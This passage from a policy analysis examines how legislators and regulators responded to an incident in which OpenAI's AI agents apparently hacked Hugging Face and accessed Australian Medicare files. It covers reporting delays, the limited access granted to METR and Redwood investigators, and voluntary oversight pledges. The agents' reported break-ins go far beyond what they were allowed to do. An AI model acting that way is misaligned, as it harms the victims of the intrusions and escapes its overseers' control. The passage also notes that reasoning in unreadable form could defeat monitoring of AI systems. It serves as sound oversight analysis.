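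The other senator was Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management. He opened a formal inquiry with 16 questions and a deadline of 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he complained that the investigators could not query the model responsible for 95% of the attack activity, and demanded the agreements that governed their work. He probably would not have known to ask about either without their report. His most serious charge, that OpenAI knew of the rogue behaviour and recklessly continued testing, depends on the June and July alerts that OpenAI itself disclosed.

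No public answer to Hawley is known. He will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take over the Senate in January, so the inquiry will continue only if his successor wants it to.

On 15 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans from the House wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. According to MeriTalk, they cited the investigators' findings as evidence that Congress should move quickly on AI legislation, and also mentioned incidents at Anthropic and Meta. They argued that the country could not depend on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, signed the letter.

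The letter ended with a warning that Congress might not get another "warning shot". One of the investigators had used the phrase in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which suggested that this warning shot might be the last. The phrase was already common, and an OpenAI employee had also used it, so the members may not have taken it from the essay.

The investigation gave Republicans and Democrats a common set of facts, which CAISI had not provided. Neither Casar nor Blumenthal cited findings from any federal agency. But there is no sign that the investigation changed a law. Mother Jones also expected little from Hawley's inquiry, because most AI bills had not reached a committee vote.

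Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess its models, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. This could have given the government a better check on OpenAI's account, but Congress would have benefited only if the agencies shared what they learned.

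### Counting the delays

An incident in Australia reached legislators more slowly. It involved access on 18 June to files from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and the Australian government on 10 September, and a parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

| Event | Date | When legislators could first learn of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 5 days |
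| OpenAI's responsibility for the break-in | 11 July | 21 July, from OpenAI | 10 days |
| First security alert at OpenAI | 27 June | By 26 August, from OpenAI's report | Up to 60 days |
| Access to Medicare files | 18 June | By 6 October, at the hearing | Up to 110 days |

Legislators learned of the break-in quickly because a victim outside OpenAI noticed it and spoke up. No one outside OpenAI witnessed the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the earlier signs as news on the day OpenAI published its report.

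It is not clear exactly when Australia's Parliament first knew. The delay would have been 84 days if the government had told members or the public on the day it heard. It was at most 110 days, the time until the hearing.

OpenAI itself did not know about the access for 44 to 74 of the first 84 days, depending on when in August it found out. The government heard 10 to 40 days after that. A law can set a deadline for reporting an incident, but only better monitoring can lead a company to discover it sooner. Under a deadline like California's, 15 days from discovery, the government might have heard no sooner than it did. Under a 72-hour deadline, it would have heard at least a week earlier.

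The Medicare access also took place eight days before the start of the period that OpenAI set for METR and Redwood, so their records would not have covered the access even if they had been complete for that period.

### When access depends on the developer

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but it did accept about $400,000 in free credits for using OpenAI's models. It says both decisions followed its standard policy. The credits funded the analysis and were not a personal reward, but the investigators could not have processed the transcripts without them or a similar sum. A public body would have to find that money itself. One investigation on this scale would use about 3% of the $13.4 million a year that the Tech FUTURES draft would authorise for GAO's technology office, before staff costs.

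The credits also worked only on OpenAI's models, one of which was under investigation. Using another company's model would have avoided this conflict, but OpenAI would have had to let its confidential transcripts pass through a competitor's systems.

The risk of losing future access is probably a bigger problem than the money. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR depends on good relationships with developers, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They admitted that these concerns had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stood by their conclusions, and praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and supplying more data on request.

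OpenAI sent the investigators comments four times between 2 and 24 August, and the investigators admit that they changed the emphasis and tone of some passages as well as correcting errors. This admission makes them more believable, but readers cannot tell which passages they softened. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. The private version they gave the company had more than 100.

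OpenAI therefore has a fuller version of the independent report than Congress does. A committee could request that version and subpoena it if necessary, since a confidentiality agreement between private parties generally does not excuse a witness from a congressional subpoena. The committee would have to weigh the value of seeing it against the risk that developers would stop inviting investigators. It might reduce that risk by reading the private version in confidence.

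METR had called for deeper investigations before it published its findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's remedies would work. It accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower investigation could supply basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was of this narrower kind.

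*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also appeared on the LessWrong forum, where one reader called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board. The board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, can inspect wreckage, subpoena records and publish its conclusions without an airline's approval. It can only recommend changes to safety rules, so a body can have strong powers to obtain information without having the power to regulate.

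Legal access may become less useful as models change. The investigators learned about the agents' motives mainly from the agents' written reasoning. Blumenthal cited warnings from safety researchers that changes in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could make this kind of investigation harder. If models do more of their reasoning in a form that people cannot read, even complete records could leave the models' motives unclear.

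State attorneys general have tried to compel outside scrutiny of OpenAI. California's Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company as part of an inquiry into this and other incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Florida's James Uthmeier asked a court to stop the company's work on frontier models unless it had third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Bonta may obtain records that the invited investigators never saw, but he is part of the state's executive branch and may keep them confidential while he considers legal action.

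### The September pledges

Developers responded to the incidents by promising more outside scrutiny. OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements, including independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier models and committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match the commitment.

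An embedded evaluator could notice things that a later investigator would have to reconstruct. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI on 27 June, with access to security alerts, could have asked why the test was continuing. METR and Redwood arrived more than two weeks after the attack ended, when OpenAI had already shut down the main model.

A legislature would gain much less if the evaluator could report only to the developer. Evaluators would need at least to be free, as METR and Redwood were, to publish the terms of their access and say whether the company had cut anything important. They would also need permission to tell a legislature promptly when the company refused them information. Since the pledges are voluntary, a developer could still end the arrangement after an awkward finding.

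The White House accord of 29 September has a similar weakness. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. CBS News describes it as voluntary standards that commit the companies to robust internal controls. The companies have since promised external auditors and a board committee to review compliance, but neither would have to report to Congress.

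In early December the deadlines for both were still ahead. The auditors' findings could stay with the companies. So could the findings of the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, if that bill did not require the verifiers to report to the Commerce Department. An audit of internal controls might also reveal little about a particular incident. For example, an auditor could confirm that a developer had a procedure for handling alerts without asking why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

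Congress could learn more by asking each company for its auditor's name and contract, and for the terms on which any embedded evaluator works. Starting in January, committee chairs with subpoena power could demand these documents and the first audit reports from any company that declined to provide them.
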